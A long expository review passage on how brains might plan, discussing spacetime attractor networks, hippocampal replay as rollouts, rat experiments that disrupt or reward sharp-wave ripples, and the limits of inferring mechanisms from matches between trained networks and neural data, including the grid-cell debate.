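Jensen and colleagues designed the spacetime attractor by hand. To find out whether training leads to the same solution, they used gradient descent to train five 800-unit recurrent networks, each on 40 million trials of the task with random rewards. Each network received the rewards only during a planning period before the first move, so it had to retain whatever it needed while it moved. Training rewarded correct next moves and penalised high firing rates and large weights, but it didn't require the network to represent any later place.

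The networks nevertheless represented the whole route. A linear decoder could read the agent's future locations from the hidden state, even when the decoder had not encountered the agent's current location in training. A decoder trained to read the location two moves ahead at one point in the trial also worked at other points, as one would expect from the conveyor belt.

The team identified the direction in the hidden state that represented each place at each moment and measured how strongly these directions drove one another. The connection strengths between successive moments had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of possible moves in the network's own maze, and 0.72 with the maps of control mazes. The second figure is high, probably because mazes on the same grid share many possible and impossible moves. The gap between the two correlations is therefore better evidence than the 0.91 alone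 that the network had learned its particular maze.

The dynamics of the trained networks matched those of the hand-built network less well. Jensen and colleagues gave the networks a choice between a good route and a slightly worse one, then stimulated the activity representing one place at one moment on the worse route. Weak stimulation had no effect, while strong stimulation switched the plan to the entire worse route, including moments they hadn't stimulated. When the stimulation ended, the hand-built network kept the worse route, but the trained networks returned to the better one. The trained networks also had weaker connections between moments further apart, and the hand-built network has no such connections. The abstract's claim that training "precisely recapitulates" the spacetime attractor is therefore too strong, though the main features agree.

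Networks trained to reach a fixed or moving goal didn't reliably learn to represent the future in this way, and they failed when tested on the task with random rewards. The simpler tasks have solutions that incur lower penalties on firing and weights, so training favoured those solutions. Networks with fewer than about 300 units failed to learn the harder task at all.

These networks also had no option to run a rollout, so the experiment can't show that training leads networks to settle rather than simulate when they can do either. The rollout agent had only 100 units and one update to choose between moving and simulating, whereas these networks had 800 units and at least 50 updates before their first move. Their success is consistent with the earlier prediction, but not a test of it, that a sufficiently large and well-trained network would gain little from rollouts.

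### A new wall without new synapses

Jensen and colleagues also trained networks on mazes that changed with every trial. These networks received the wall positions as input and performed almost as well as networks trained in a single maze, even though their weights stayed fixed during testing. The researchers tried this because a map stored in the connections seems too rigid for a maze with movable walls, since the network would keep planning routes through a new wall until its synapses changed.

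These networks had learned to represent moves instead of places. For example, one pattern of activity represents going from B to C two actions from now, and it excites the patterns for moves that could come just before or after it. An input that signals a wall between B and C suppresses this move at every future moment, and the network settles on a route made of the remaining moves. In the row of three places, this would leave no route to C, but in a larger maze the network would find a detour.

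This requires a larger network, because most places have several moves leading out of them. The connections must include every move that is possible in at least one of the mazes, because input about walls can remove a move but no input can add one that the network never learned.

In their simulation of rat replay, Widloski and Foster had to weaken the connections across each new barrier. In the trained networks, an input can have the same effect without changing any connection, although nobody has shown that the hippocampus works this way.

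### How much of the plan is in the input?

In the reviews eLife published of the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer objected that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan. These inputs specify how rewarding each place will be at each future moment, and working that out should be part of planning. The network might then only be processing a sequence it was given.

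The fixed-goal task partly answers this. Every future moment in that task receives the same reward input, which encodes where the food is but not how to get there. In the three-place example, the input favours C at both moment 1 and moment 2, and only the connections make the network choose B first. The random-reward task also requires real computation, because the agent sometimes has to accept a low reward now to reach a higher one later.

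The objection is harder to dismiss when the goal moves. An animal chasing prey has to predict where the prey will be, but the model is given this prediction as an input. Jensen and colleagues accept this limitation. They define planning as finding a good route when the rewards are known, and assume that the network has this information. In an appendix, they suggest several places it could come from, including general knowledge, instructions, and signals from the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex. A second spacetime attractor that plans in larger steps could also provide it.

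The same reviewer questioned whether the network is an attractor, because the trained networks ran for only a few time steps and their units changed slowly. A second reviewer asked whether the plans would last without continuous input. When Jensen and colleagues removed the reward input from the hand-built version, the plan dissolved into diffuse activity around the starting place, and they describe its stable states as dependent on input. The trained networks could act on a plan for several moves after the reward input stopped, so they at least retained the information they needed.

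The second reviewer considered the short planning horizon possibly the most important limitation. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of future moments, and noise makes long plans unreliable. Failed plans typically jump straight from the start to the goal. Jensen and colleagues reply that people rarely plan more than six or seven steps ahead at one level of detail. They also planned a route of 40 moves by stacking two attractors, one for the route between regions and the other for the steps to the next region. However, the researchers chose the regions themselves, so the network didn't have to discover a useful way to divide the maze.

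In its final assessment, eLife called the study by Jensen and colleagues "fundamental" and its evidence "compelling". This assessment covers the computational work, since the team acknowledges that existing recordings can't test the theory directly. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) describes plans to test it in the brain, including whether neurons that represent incompatible futures inhibit one another. The theory also predicts that stimulating neurons that represent a place at a particular delay should draw the animal toward that place after the corresponding number of actions.

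### Other ways to plan in parallel

The spacetime attractor is an approximate form of planning as inference, which treats a good outcome as if it had already been observed and infers the route that most probably led to it. Exact inference requires messages that pass forward from the present and backward from the future. According to Jensen and colleagues, a brain would need three groups of neurons for each moment to represent these messages and their product separately, while the spacetime attractor needs only one. George (2026) favours belief propagation, the general method behind such messages, in *Why belief propagation might be a better framework for planning in the prefrontal cortex*, a commentary presented as the "missing eLife review" of the paper by Jensen and colleagues.

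In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses belief propagation and compared it with earlier recordings. In one experiment, monkeys moved a cursor through a five-by-five maze with a joystick. Before the first movement, different neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex represented the first, second and third cursor movements at the same time. The model has separate neurons for each of five actions at each of three steps. When it receives the goal, the possible actions at all three steps compete in parallel. Activity for moves blocked by a wall falls immediately, and activity for the first move of the chosen route rises fastest.

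The model also reproduced recordings from monkeys that had to remember three targets and look at them in order, in which activity for the first, second and third targets varied along nearly perpendicular directions. Both results depend heavily on Donnarumma and colleagues' choice to give each step its own neurons. The first move's head start is more informative because it emerged from the inference.

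Simultaneous activity shows that the prefrontal cortex can hold a whole plan, but not how the plan was formed. A monkey could simulate a route step by step and store each move as it went. The crucial evidence would come from activity while the plan is forming. If the brain works out the steps of a route in parallel, changing the goal should alter several steps of the plan together, without activity that represents the places in between one after another.

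A game-playing network provides evidence that parallel planning can also emerge from reward alone, without correct moves to copy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent has neither a rollout routine nor a separate world model. Its hidden state has the same grid layout as the board and updates three times before each move. From the hidden state at each square, linear decoders could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The planned paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered the hidden state to favour a longer route than the one the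 agent normally took. The agent then walked the longer route in 90–99% of levels, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28–34% after random changes of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 56–81% and 4–32%.

### What is left for replay to do

Rollouts are therefore sufficient for planning but not necessary. An animal that takes a sensible detour may have chosen the route without simulating it, so good planning is not in itself evidence that replay contributed. Longer pauses far from the goal are not in themselves evidence of replay either. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the time their network needs to settle grows roughly in proportion to the number of moments it plans ahead, so it too could take longer when the goal is distant.

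Jensen and colleagues suggest that the spacetime attractor complements replay. In their proposal, the prefrontal cortex settles quickly on a plan where the possible moves are familiar, and the brain searches step by step in new environments, where the connections don't yet contain a map. The two could also work together. A partial plan in the prefrontal cortex could steer hippocampal replay or theta sequences toward promising routes, and the prefrontal cortex could then update its plan according to where those routes lead, as the rollout agent does.

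Replay could also help build the attractor. The network needs a copy of the same map between every pair of successive moments, and learning each copy separately from experience would be slow. If the hippocampus stored a few journeys and replayed them to the prefrontal cortex during rest or sleep, the same journeys could train all the copies. Replay would then prepare the animal to plan without being part of the planning, much as in theories where its benefits are delayed.

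How brain regions divide the work of planning may depend on the task. Jensen and colleagues point out that mice without a cortex can still solve some spatial memory tasks, and think many laboratory tasks may rely on simpler mechanisms in the hippocampus or basal ganglia. Their theory applies most clearly when the right place to be changes from moment to moment. In the rat experiments on replay, the home well stayed in one place throughout a session, so those experiments are poorly suited to revealing a spacetime attractor even if rats have one.

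## Whether replay changes the animal's next choice

A rat may be able to plan without replay, and its replays may only reflect a decision it has already made. To find out whether replay influences a choice, experimenters have to change the replay and see whether the choice changes too. Several groups have interrupted or prolonged ripples in rats, or rewarded the animals for producing particular hippocampal activity. The results partly conflict, and most of the manipulations affected more than planning.

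### The predicted shift in prefrontal activity

In the rollout model, prefrontal activity determines the policy and each replay adjusts it. Jensen and colleagues predict that a replay should make the replayed actions more likely if the path turns out better than expected, and less likely if it turns out worse.

Suppose a rat can leave a well to the east or the west, and prefrontal recordings reveal the probability $p$ that it will go east. A replay now starts to the east. Let $R$ be 1 if the replay is successful and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ be the success rate the brain expects. If the brain follows the policy gradient that the trained agent approximates, a small change in prefrontal activity gives

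$$\Delta \log p \approx \eta\,(R - b),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the shift. If the brain expects half of all replays to succeed, a success raises $\log p$ by $0.5\,\eta$ and a failure lowers it by the same amount. If it expects 90% to succeed, a success raises it by only $0.1\,\eta$, while a failure lowers it by $0.9\,\eta$. Failed replays should therefore have the larger effect in a rat that knows the maze well, and an experimenter who blocked only the successful ones might see almost nothing even if the model were correct.

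The shift should also follow the replay within the same pause, which a decision made beforehand would not predict.

### Stopping and prolonging ripples

Most interventions target sharp-wave ripples, because a computer can detect a ripple quickly without decoding the path it contains. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (2012), Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues electrically disrupted awake ripples while rats learned to visit the arms of a three-arm maze in the order centre, left, centre, right. From a side arm the correct move was always back to the centre, but from the centre the rat had to choose the side arm it had not just visited. Rats with disrupted ripples learned this outward choice more slowly, but their return to the centre was unaffected.

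In 2019 another group instead lengthened ripples in rats on a similar maze. Whenever a ripple began, they activated hippocampal cells with light for 100 milliseconds, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. The rats made more correct outward choices than in sessions without light or with light delivered 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after each ripple. They also reached 80% correct sooner. Performance on the return to the centre again didn't change. In five rats, cutting ripples short made outward choices worse.

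Both experiments show that awake ripples contribute to performance, and the effect appeared only where the rat chose between two options. The prolonged ripples also recruited additional cells, many with place fields in the side arms, so the added activity often represented places the rat could go next. However, the comparison was between whole sessions, so it doesn't show that a rat turned toward the arm a particular ripple had represented.

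The outward choice also requires more memory than the return, because the rat has to remember which side arm it visited last. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) add in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* that the rats in these experiments were learning an unfamiliar rule over several days. Ripples might have helped them learn the rule gradually, or switch to a habit of repeating the turns left, left, right, right, which solves the task without a map.

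Stopping ripples can impair memory even when the animal has no choice to make. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that eliminating ripples after training made rats perform worse on a spatial task. In *Impaired spatial learning and suppression of sharp wave ripples by cholinergic activation* (2021), Jarzebowski, Tang and colleagues stimulated acetylcholine-releasing neurons in mice. Stimulation at the goal reduced ripples and impaired memory formation, while stimulation on the way there did not impair it. Acetylcholine does more than reduce ripples, but the timing suggests that what happens after an animal reaches its goal matters for learning. A rat that chooses badly after its ripples are disrupted may therefore have failed to plan, or it may not have learned or remembered what it needed to plan.

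### Learning a new route within an hour

Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, studied rats learning a new route in a single session. They first trained the rats to run from a start area to a checkpoint with a little chocolate milk, then to a goal with ten times as much. After 11 to 14 trials, the researchers moved the checkpoint. The rats at first kept to the old route, then tried detours, and finally settled on the direct route through the new checkpoint. The five rats with recordings took 26 trials on average, or about half an hour.

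In other rats, the researchers disrupted ripples after the checkpoint moved. These rats first took the new direct route as early as controls did and needed no more trials to reach the learning point, defined from each rat's learning curve. But once they had taken the direct route, they were more likely to change routes from one trial to the next. Pulses delivered 250 milliseconds late didn't have this effect.

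Disrupting ripples did not delay rats in finding an efficient route, but it made them follow the route less reliably. This suggests that rats don't need replay to find a good route, and that ripples help to reinforce it. Planning could still explain the result if a rat works out its route again on every trial and does so less consistently without replay.

The recordings complicate both explanations. In the last third of the learning phase, ripple activity came to represent the direct path from the start to the new checkpoint more often than any other path, although the rats had rarely run it. This increase began on average about 16 trials before the learning point, with a standard deviation of 19.5 trials. The activity therefore didn't just reflect an established habit. However, the rats didn't adopt the path as soon as their hippocampus began to represent it, and Igata and colleagues conclude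 that replay doesn't necessarily change behaviour immediately. The rollout model allows some delay, since several small shifts may be needed before a new route becomes the preferred one. A delay of 16 trials would be hard to explain with this model if many successful replays occurred in that time.

### Familiar tasks with new places to remember

Deceuninck and Kloosterman separated the immediate effects of ripples from the slow learning of a rule. They first trained rats until they knew the rules, then gave them new locations to remember on every trial or every day. Five rats took part in each of three tasks:

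- In the first task, a rat visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to visit the other four without an error. The four arms changed on every trial.
- In the second, four of eight arms held food each day, and the rat had 25 trials to learn which ones.
- In the third, the rat had to learn a new order for visiting four arms each day.

A computer detected ripples and triggered an electrical pulse that stopped them. In control trials or sessions, the pulse came 150 to 250 milliseconds later or not at all.

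| Measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed pulse | No pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Second task: late trials without an error | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| Third task: correct visits late in the session | 85% | 87% | 85% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Without ripples, the rats ran at the same speed and their visits took no longer, so they didn't seem to hesitate more. Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that awake ripples probably matter over hours or longer, which fits the doubts in *Awake replay* about a direct role in decisions.

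This is the best interventional evidence against an immediate role, but it doesn't exclude a modest one. The first task had about 150 trials in each condition. If we treat them as independent, disruption could plausibly have changed performance by anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 5, compared with the delayed pulse. Blocking all rollouts reduced the maze agent's rewards by about 13%. The same proportional loss here would lower the share of trials without an error from 73% to about 63%, which is within that range. This comparison is rough because rewards per episode and trials without an error are different measures.

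Another limitation is that the pulses came late. The computer needed about 37 milliseconds to detect a ripple. By then, ripples longer than 100 milliseconds were typically a third complete, and the shorter ones, about three-quarters of the total, were 58% complete. Some of the content could therefore have already reached the rest of the brain. But in the rollout model a replay's outcome is known only at its end, so even a late pulse should often remove the information that matters most. The study also had no task in which disruption did impair performance, although the same laboratory had earlier used the same method after learning and found weaker memory for highly rewarded places.

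The tasks are also a poor test of planning. The rats had to remember which arms to visit, but they didn't have to find a way around walls. They were also highly practised, and Deceuninck and Kloosterman can't rule out that the rats had learned a strategy that relied mainly on other brain areas. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that ripples hold recent locations in memory from one moment to the next than against the idea that replay helps a rat find a detour.

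### Silencing the hippocampus at the moment of choice

In a 2026 experiment reported in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, rats found a food pellet in one of six sand-filled wells and had to choose the correct well again 90 minutes later. One form of training encouraged them to use a map of the surroundings, and another encouraged them to remember turns relative to their own body. The researchers recorded hippocampal activity under both strategies, then used light to inactivate the hippocampus just as the rats were deciding where to go.

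The Russian news site Monavista Daily (2026) reported that hippocampal neurons represented the coming route before the first step when rats used the map, but not when they followed learned turns. Silencing the hippocampus at the moment of decision eliminated map-based choices but did not affect learned routes.

Disrupted slow memory storage is an unlikely explanation, since silencing the hippocampus 90 minutes after the rat found the pellet is too late to stop the rat storing the location. The contrast between strategies also makes it unlikely that the light just confused the rats or stopped them moving. But a rat using a map has to recall which well held the food and recognise where it is starting from, and silencing the hippocampus could disrupt either ability as well as replay. It also stops activity outside ripples that represents distant places.

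*Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice*, a preprint by Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues from the same group, makes a stronger claim in its title than the published paper does. To show that reactivation itself is required, an experiment would have to remove it while leaving other hippocampal activity intact.

### Rewarding rats for ripples and for places

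Feedback methods train a rat to produce a chosen pattern of hippocampal activity more often, without stimulating its brain. A computer monitors the activity and delivers food when the pattern appears.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, added neurofeedback training to the eight-arm maze task in which rats had continued to replay old goals. Before choosing an arm, a rat had to hold its nose in one of two ports. One port gave food only after a large ripple, while the other gave it after a similar wait, regardless of ripples. In the four trained rats, ripples before the food were about twice as frequent at the first port as at the second. Replay of distant parts of the maze also increased, with the same bias toward previous goals as in untrained rats.

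The additional replay did not measurably change the rats' next choice. When searching for a new goal, they were no better at avoiding arms they had already tried. Once they knew the goal, they returned to it equally often after either port, and their error rates were similar.

The rollout model predicts that a replay should improve the next decision only if it evaluates the rat's present options. Many of these replays depicted old goals, so this result is not strong evidence against the model. The manipulation was also weaker by the time the rat chose. After receiving food, the trained rats left the port about twice as quickly as untrained rats and produced fewer ripples there, so their total number of ripples per visit was no different from that of untrained rats. Over the whole visit, replay of distant places was still slightly more frequent at the feedback port than at the other port.

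In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) rewarded rats for representing a particular place instead of for producing ripples. Six rats first explored a Y-shaped maze and then had to stay near a central port from which they couldn't see the ends of the arms. Every 6 milliseconds, a computer decoded the place their hippocampus represented. If it was the end of the target arm, a tone signaled that food was available at the port. After training, the rats represented the target place about twice as often as in sessions that rewarded them for turning their heads. The target moved to the other arm every three days, and the rats adapted.

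Rats can therefore learn to influence what their hippocampus represents, which an animal would need to do to plan by choosing which option to simulate. But 65–75% of these events represented only the target or jumped straight there rather than replaying a path, and only 1–4% ran in sequence down the length of the arm. Only 6–11% occurred during ripples, and training did not reliably increase representations of the target within ripples. Coulter and colleagues suggest that ripple content is harder to control, which fits the view that ripples serve memory more than immediate decisions. To get the food, the rats only had to poke their noses into the central port within three seconds of the tone. They didn't have to choose between the arms, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a representation can change a choice.

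### Recordings from both brain regions

Simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex come closer to the rollout model's prediction. Shin, Tang and colleagues found that activity in the two regions was coordinated during replays of the coming path. This could support the prediction, but a rat that had already chosen its path would probably show the same coordination, since both regions would represent the same intention.

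The order of events is also uncertain. Coulter and colleagues cite studies in which several cortical regions, including the prefrontal cortex, are active before, during and after the hippocampus represents a distant place. Earlier prefrontal activity could select what the hippocampus replays, and later activity could register the result. The rollout model needs both, so coordination between the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus is consistent with the model but doesn't test its main claim.

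To test that claim, researchers would have to estimate the rat's policy from prefrontal activity just before and just after each replay, then compare successful and unsuccessful replays that begin with the same step. Jensen and colleagues think electrical recordings from rodents would suit this best, but suggest magnetoencephalography as an option in people. Even if the policy shifted in the predicted direction, the replay might not be the cause, because another region could evaluate the route and send signals to both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Ruling this out requires an intervention that depends on the replay's content.

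### Interrupting replays according to their outcome

The arena with movable walls would be a good place for such an experiment, because a rat there has to find new routes to a known goal. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. While the rat runs, a computer learns which places its hippocampal cells represent.
2. While the rat waits at a random well, the computer decodes each replay as it unfolds and predicts whether it will reach home without crossing a wall.
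3. At the first replay of the type under study, the computer chooses at random between an immediate pulse, which interrupts the replay, and a pulse about 250 milliseconds later, which lets it finish. It treats every further replay of that type in the same pause in the same way.
4. The researchers compare the rat's next step after immediate and delayed pulses, separately for successful and unsuccessful replays.

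In the third step, the computer randomly chooses whether to interrupt a replay, which controls for the rat's prior intention. A rat that has already decided to go east should do so equally often after interrupted and completed replays, because the computer's choice doesn't depend on that decision. If the replay contributes to the rat's choice, the two rates should differ.

| If replay... | Interrupting successful replays | Interrupting unsuccessful replays | Later behaviour |
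|---|---|---|---|
| guides the next choice | The rat takes the replayed first step less often | The rat takes it more often | No lasting change needed |
| updates stored values | The same change is possible, because the replay starts where the rat stands | The same change is possible | The change persists on later visits |
| maintains memories | No immediate change | No immediate change | Memory of the interrupted paths weakens |
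| is a by-product of noise | No change | No change | No change |

If the prefrontal cortex can settle on a route without replay, replay shouldn't change the animal's next choice in a familiar layout. It might still do so just after the walls change, before the prefrontal cortex has an accurate map of the possible moves. Experimenters should therefore test both situations.

The opposite effects in the first row are hard to explain if the pulse only disturbed the rat in ways unrelated to planning. Such a disturbance could make the rat less likely to follow a successful replay, but there is no obvious reason it would make the rat more likely to follow a failed one.

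The main technical difficulty is that a replay's outcome isn't certain until it ends. Coulter and colleagues' system took about 30 milliseconds to decode activity, and a replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds. The computer would have to predict success from the first part of the path, and it would sometimes be wrong. If the pulse stopped a successful replay just short of the goal, the replay might also look like a failure to the rest of the brain and push the rat away from a good route instead of leaving its policy unchanged. For failed replays, the pulse would have to come before the brain registered the failure. Detecting replays through ripples alone would miss those that occur without one, so the computer should decode the cells' activity continuously.

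Rats might also replace the replays they lose. In Deceuninck and Kloosterman's third task, the computer detected 0.58 ripples per second during pauses on the maze when it disrupted the ripples, compared with 0.46 when the pulses came late. Because rats might compensate in this way, the computer should treat all replays of the same type alike within a pause.

If interrupting successful replays lowered the share of trips that begin with the replayed step from 80% to 70%, the experiment would need about 290 pauses in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every pause were independent. That is nearly twice the number of trials per condition in Deceuninck and Kloosterman's first task. Recording from the prefrontal cortex at the same time would help, because each replay would then provide its own measurement.

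## What a match between a trained network and a brain can show

The case that rats plan with replay depends largely on a resemblance between rats and the rollout agent, and will until someone interrupts replays according to their outcome. The agent plans, its rollouts look like replay, and rats act on their replays roughly as the agent acts on its rollouts. The competing accounts differ on what replay is for and on how much such a resemblance can prove.

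### Showing that a mechanism could work

Jensen and colleagues say in their paper's title that their model "explains" replay and human behaviour, but in the text they conclude more cautiously that a replay-like mechanism "could, in principle," improve decisions in a way that fits what people do.

The agent supports the weaker claim that replay could be used for planning. This claim isn't trivial, because the agent avoids two difficulties that might have ruled it out. First, most theories of learning from replay rely on dopamine to change synapses, and Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be too slow to affect a choice the animal is about to make. In their agent, a single rollout changes the next move without changing any weights. Second, some earlier models had to compute a plan before they could decide whether to use it, so skipping the plan saved no computation. The agent instead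 learns from experience where rollouts tend to be worth the time they take.

Researchers would need more evidence than a match with the network to show that the brain uses this mechanism. The brain would need counterparts to the components that the designers supplied, such as the function that produces the agent's input on each imagined square. Even with all of those components, it might choose its routes in another way.

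### The argument from resemblance

One could argue that the brain plans because a model that resembles it plans. Guest and Martin (2023) examine arguments of this form in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They reconstruct the usual premise as the claim that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do. Given that premise, a good correlation would be enough to show that the model does what humans do, but they doubt that anyone would defend the premise if it were stated openly.

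A model that uses the same mechanism as people should produce output that correlates with theirs. Inferring the shared mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when a street-cleaning truck may have passed.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical from the front, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but opening one won't show you how the other works. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases like this, where different mechanisms produce the same behavior. The rollout agent and the spacetime attractor are another example. Both find good routes through a maze, but only the rollout agent steps through the route in advance.

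Researchers also tend to count a match as evidence for a model without counting a failure as evidence against it. Guest and Martin give the example of image-recognition networks, which may label a panda as a gibbon after changes to the picture that people can't see. Most researchers respond by looking for a way to modify the network, and few conclude that it works differently from human vision.

The rats' waiting times are a milder case. They did not depend on the distance to the goal, but Jensen and colleagues argue that this is not evidence against the model because of the enforced delay before the next reward. If so, a positive correlation between waiting time and distance should not have counted as evidence for the model either.

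Guest and Martin consider networks useful models of the brain, both as proofs of concept and as possible accounts of mechanism. They regard a good fit as necessary but not sufficient.

### How much a match is worth

A better version of the argument gives up certainty and deals in probabilities. A match supports an account to the degree that rival accounts make the match unlikely. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that replay guides the rat's next choice, $R$ the hypothesis that replay only reflects a choice the rat has already made, and $M$ a match between agent and rat. Bayes' rule gives

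$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(R \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid R)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the match doesn't change the odds between $G$ and $R$. The numbers below are invented, for a case where $G$ and $R$ are the only options and each has a prior probability of 50%.

The designers built in the first feature by giving the rollouts the form of local forward replay, so the match was certain under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and $G$ stays at 50%. The existence of local forward replay in rats may still favour one hypothesis, but we can make that argument without a network.

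The agent learned to follow the first step of a simulated path more often if the path succeeds, and rats show the same pattern with their replays. If this pattern were 80% likely under $G$ and only 20% likely under $R$, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and the probability of $G$ would rise from 50% to 80%. But under $R$, an earlier decision to go home could easily produce the pattern too. If the pattern is therefore 70% likely under $R$, the ratio is 8/7 and the probability of $G$ rises only to 53%.

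A learned feature can thus be informative because training might have produced something else. How informative it is depends on the rivals.

Matches can also overlap as evidence. Before trips home, the rats' replays avoid walls and favour the home well, and successful replays tend to start in the direction of the rat's next step. If these three findings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 8 and $G$ would reach 89%. But a rat with a current map and a firm intention to go home would probably show all three. If they always occurred together, they would count as one finding, and $G$ would reach only 67%.

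### The matches one by one

| Match between the agent and animals | Where it comes from in the agent | What else would predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Paths start at the current position and run outward | Built in | A network that drifts from the place its surroundings stimulate |
| A simulation takes about a tenth of a second | Built in | No rival needed, because the designers chose the duration |
| Paths avoid walls | Learned, but almost guaranteed by training the world model | Memory reactivation based on walking distance |
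| Paths favour the goal | Learned, but almost guaranteed by training the policy | Value learning, or upkeep of memories of a well-rewarded place |
| Pauses are longer far from the goal | Learned | Any planner that needs more time for longer routes |
| Pauses still agree slightly once distance and step are removed | Learned | Unknown, because the comparison included no other planner |
| The next step matches successful paths more often | Learned | A decision made before the replay |
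| Later paths in a pause succeed more often | Learned | Recovery from neural fatigue, or stopping after a success |

Every strong effect in the table has a rival explanation. The agreement in pauses that remains after the controls has no established rival explanation, but it is very weak. The last two rows are closer to the agent's actual mechanism, and their alternative explanations are specific enough to test.

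Chen and colleagues describe the match between their agent's hidden state and recordings from macaque orbitofrontal cortex as "mechanistic evidence" that this region helps control thinking. But any network that has to keep one value while taking in another might rotate the first value to a new direction, whether or not it controls its own computations. The agent did not control its computations in this test. To support their claim, they would need to show that a network that performs the task without selecting computations fails to reproduce the rotation.

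### The precedent of grid cells

Neuroscientists have long argued about this kind of inference in the case of grid cells, which lie in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

In 2018 two groups reported lattice-like units in networks trained on path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) obtained regular hexagonal lattices that looked much more like those of real cells. A natural inference is that brains, like these networks, develop grid cells because they learn to track position.

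In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how dependable this result was by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training settings and output targets. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square. Few formed anything like a lattice, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed the threshold.

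Whether lattices appeared depended on the pattern that the output units had to produce. They did not appear when the networks had to output coordinates, and almost never appeared when the networks had to output simple bumps of activity resembling place cells. They did appear with a particular target in which each output unit was excited near its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it, a ring that real place cells don't have.

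A simplified calculation in one dimension shows why the ring matters. Let the similarity between the targets at two places a distance $d$ apart be

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2},$$

where the first term is excitation with strength $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and the second is the broader suppression. Training favours the spatial frequency that is strongest in $f$. Without suppression this frequency is zero, which means that nothing repeats. With enough suppression it is

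$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma_E^2-\sigma_I^2}\,\ln\frac{\alpha_E\,\sigma_E^3}{\alpha_I\,\sigma_I^3}},$$

and the pattern repeats every $2\pi/k^*$. With equal strengths and widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, it repeats every 64 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing to 128.

Researchers therefore set the grid spacing when they choose the target, and Schaeffer and colleagues also found this in the trained networks. Each network usually developed only one spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells form several groups whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4.

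Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge the role of the target. They report that hexagonal lattices require both the suppressive ring and a rule that firing rates can't be negative, and they offer a theory of when lattices will be square, irregular or hexagonal. They defend training as a less biased way to search for possible circuits than designing each one by hand. But one of their own comparisons shows that the lattice alone is poor evidence for path integration. A simple network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration also formed hexagonal lattices when given the same kind of target and a similar constraint on its connections.

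In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer a reply to their earlier criticism. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the researchers who replied took the criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning and claimed that, with the right settings, simple bump-shaped targets could produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that these lattices were square and came from a more elaborate architecture. The lattices disappeared when dropout, the random silencing of units during training, was reduced, although the networks still tracked position. They say their complaint was that researchers had chosen a target that leads to grid cells and then presented the grid cells as a result of path integration, not that networks need tuning.

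Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute. They think the need for particular settings isn't fatal, because the brain could use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic target a serious problem. They also find that path integration helps explain why all the lattices within one group of real grid cells have the same orientation. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but some are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. When the models also have to perform path integration, the lattices line up.

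So the hexagons, though striking, did much less to distinguish the accounts than their alignment did. Interventions support the same conclusion. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. In the debate about replay, the form of the rollouts is similarly striking but does little to distinguish the accounts. Researchers still need a feature of replay that, like the alignment, would do so, one that appears only in networks that plan.

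High overall scores can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a study in which trained networks predicted mouse entorhinal recordings almost as well as other mice did, although such networks contain few grid cells. They suspect that networks with more varied activity give a regression more signals to combine. Prediction did improve with the dimensionality of the networks' activity, but they caution that this evidence is preliminary. The comparison with human thinking times avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's probability of choosing a rollout and fits no weights to the human data.

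### One task, several solutions

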